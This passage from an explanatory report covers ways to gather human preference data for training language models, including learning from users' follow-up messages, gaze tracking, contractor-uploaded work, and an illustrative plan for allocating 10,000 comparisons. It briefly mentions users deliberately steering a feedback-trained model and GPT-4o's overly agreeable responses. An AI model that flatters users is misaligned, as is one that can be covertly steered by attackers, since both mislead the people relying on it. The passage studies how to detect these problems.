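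Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether the follow-up helps. They had a model rewrite unsatisfactory responses, either with the user's feedback or from scratch. They then trained a Llama model to prefer the rewrites and used OpenAI's o3 to compare the results with ChatGPT's original responses, taking into account what each user had seemed to want in the past.

| Llama model | Win rate against ChatGPT's responses |
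|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites from scratch | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that used the feedback | 52.0% |

About 14 of the 20 points came from rewriting without the feedback, and the feedback added about six. When Jin and colleagues kept all the rewrites made with feedback, the gain was only 2.5 points. To get the full gain, they had to discard weak rewrites using an existing reward model, so their method still relied on preferences collected elsewhere.

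As in HelpSteer2, ChatGPT's responses were replaced but the users' messages were kept, so some complaints may not have fitted the new responses. In a separate test, ten people preferred the model trained with feedback to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time, but they were also third-party raters, because the prompts came from WildChat users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a second response. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the response it has already given:

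$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{token}_i \text{ given the prompt and the next message})}{P(\text{token}_i \text{ given the prompt})}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the response. Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO", the assistant adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.40 to 0.10, A is ln(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, and training makes that word less likely. In the researchers' examples, an unrelated message, such as a new arithmetic question, barely changed the probabilities.

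Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for useful feedback modestly raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations raised the win rate to 50.7% but lowered the model's score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, from 14.0 to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model that learns this way, because the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attack.

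Liu and colleagues found a trade-off. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to WildChat prompts that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two models to imitate the responses. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench of longer, more detailed ones. Higher scores are better on both tests, but the scales differ.

| Model and test | New responses written without the complaint | New responses written with the complaint |
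|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7b, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely. For example, the tenant explains in her follow-up that she needs the dates, but her original prompt is still "make this shorter". A model trained to answer that prompt with the longer email may start keeping dates for people who don't want them.

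How people behave while reading responses gives some evidence of their preferences, even if they write nothing. Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 questions from 59 Mechanical Turk workers and recorded their mouse movements and, through webcams, where they looked as they read responses. A reward model that used these signals predicted preferences correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. The workers were paid and knew about the recording, but many ordinary users would probably object to a webcam tracking their eyes. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM-X participants viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from chat history or personal characteristics.

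### Paid participants who bring their own tasks

A developer can also pay people to bring something they really need help with. PRISM-X did this in a limited way when it asked participants to talk about their emotional wellbeing, for example to describe their feelings or ask for advice about stress. Their feelings may have been real, but the researchers chose the subject and the time, so a participant with nothing on their mind still had to think of something to say.

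Work tasks are harder to collect because they often belong to somebody else. OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors for work from past or current jobs, such as code and presentations, together with the original request for it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report by WIRED. The original request supplies some of the workplace context that an invented exercise would lack.

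Contractors had to remove personal and confidential information before uploading their work, and OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for advice on how to do it. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* reports that legal experts were concerned because the arrangement relies almost entirely on each contractor to recognise a company's secrets. An engineer may remove a client's name without realising that the design itself is confidential. A more cautious engineer may upload only dull, harmless tasks, which would make the collection less representative of the job.

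These files pair each request with one finished piece of work, so they contain no comparisons and aren't a preference dataset. OpenAI could create one by having a model attempt the same task and asking the contractor to choose between two attempts. The contractor would know a lot about the task, but the request probably came from a manager or client, who may have wanted something the contractor never understood.

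One advantage of using finished tasks is that the rater knows how they turned out. If the tenant brings an email she sent last month, she knows that her landlord ignored it and that the tribunal later asked for the dates. She can use this to judge new versions, although she may blame the wording even if her landlord would have ignored any email.

### Combining prompts and judges

Workers can also write prompts to match observed use and judge the responses themselves, although the needs behind those prompts are still invented. OpenAI's contractors based such prompts on waitlist applications.

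The author and independent raters can also judge the same responses. Chiang and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena and reported good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' judgments. Comparing the judgments can show which kinds of prompt the author needs to judge, but not whose judgment is better when they differ. This design also avoids comparing agreement figures from separate projects, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

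### Dividing 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons for a general assistant, has permission to use the prompts, and pays the same for every judgment. In practice, specialists' judgments would cost more and users' votes would cost less. The figures in this example are invented.

| Source | Judge | Comparisons | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side votes | The user who wrote the prompt | 3,500 | Real requests, judged by people who need the answer |
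| Collected everyday prompts | General raters | 2,000 | Includes prompts from people who never vote |
| Collected specialist prompts | Specialists in the subject | 1,500 | Catches errors that users can't see |
| Participants' own tasks | The participant | 1,500 | Long conversations, with someone the developer can question later |
| Prompts written to fill gaps | The worker who wrote them | 500 | Rare cases, such as questions with false premises |
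| Double rating | Two strangers for each of 500 prompts | 1,000 | Shows where strangers misjudge authors |

The double rating should come early, while the developer can still change the plan. It uses the first 500 comparisons from users and participants, half on requests for information and half on requests for letters or personal advice. Two strangers then judge each pair of responses without seeing which one the prompt's author chose.

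| Kind of request | Both strangers agree with the author | The strangers disagree with each other | Both strangers disagree with the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (250) | 153 | 63 | 34 |
| Letters and advice (250) | 127 | 55 | 68 |

If authors judged in the same way as strangers, each of the three people would be the odd one out about equally often. On requests for information, the two strangers were the odd one out 63 times between them, about 32 each, and the author 34 times, so the developer has no evidence here that authors judge differently. On requests for letters and advice, each stranger was the odd one out about 28 times and the author 68 times. The strangers agreed with each other slightly more often on these requests than on requests for information (78% against 75%), so a developer who looked only at their agreement would have thought they were judging letters well.

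The developer still needs to find out why the authors' choices differed from the strangers'. It can ask participants for a one-sentence reason and show it to new raters. If most of the new raters then choose the author's response, the original strangers probably lacked information. The developer could then move 1,000 comparisons about letters and advice from general raters to participants with their own tasks, and move 600 comparisons about information from those participants to general raters. It should also consider adding the authors' reasons to the prompts, because the reward model doesn't otherwise receive them. If the new raters still reject the authors' choices, the cause may be taste, error or flattery, and paying for more authors' judgments would add more of it to the data.

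A second check could change how many comparisons the developer gets from users. Suppose specialists use 200 of their 1,500 comparisons to review users' votes on health, law and money, and find that in 30 cases the user chose a response with a serious error that the other response avoided. The developer might decide that 15% is too many and give specialists all 700 comparisons it had planned to get from users on these subjects.

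| Source | First plan | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side votes | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| Collected everyday prompts | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Collected specialist prompts | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Participants' own tasks | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Prompts written to fill gaps | 500 | 500 |
| Double rating | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Neither check would reliably detect the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because an agreeable response can be free of factual errors. To detect it, the developer could pay for 300 extra judgments and ask participants to choose again two weeks later, after acting on the advice. Suppose 60 people change their minds between a more agreeable response and a less agreeable one. If about 30 move in each direction, the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. If 48 move to the less agreeable response, the developer should rely on the later choices and have strangers judge more of the requests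 in which people seek approval.
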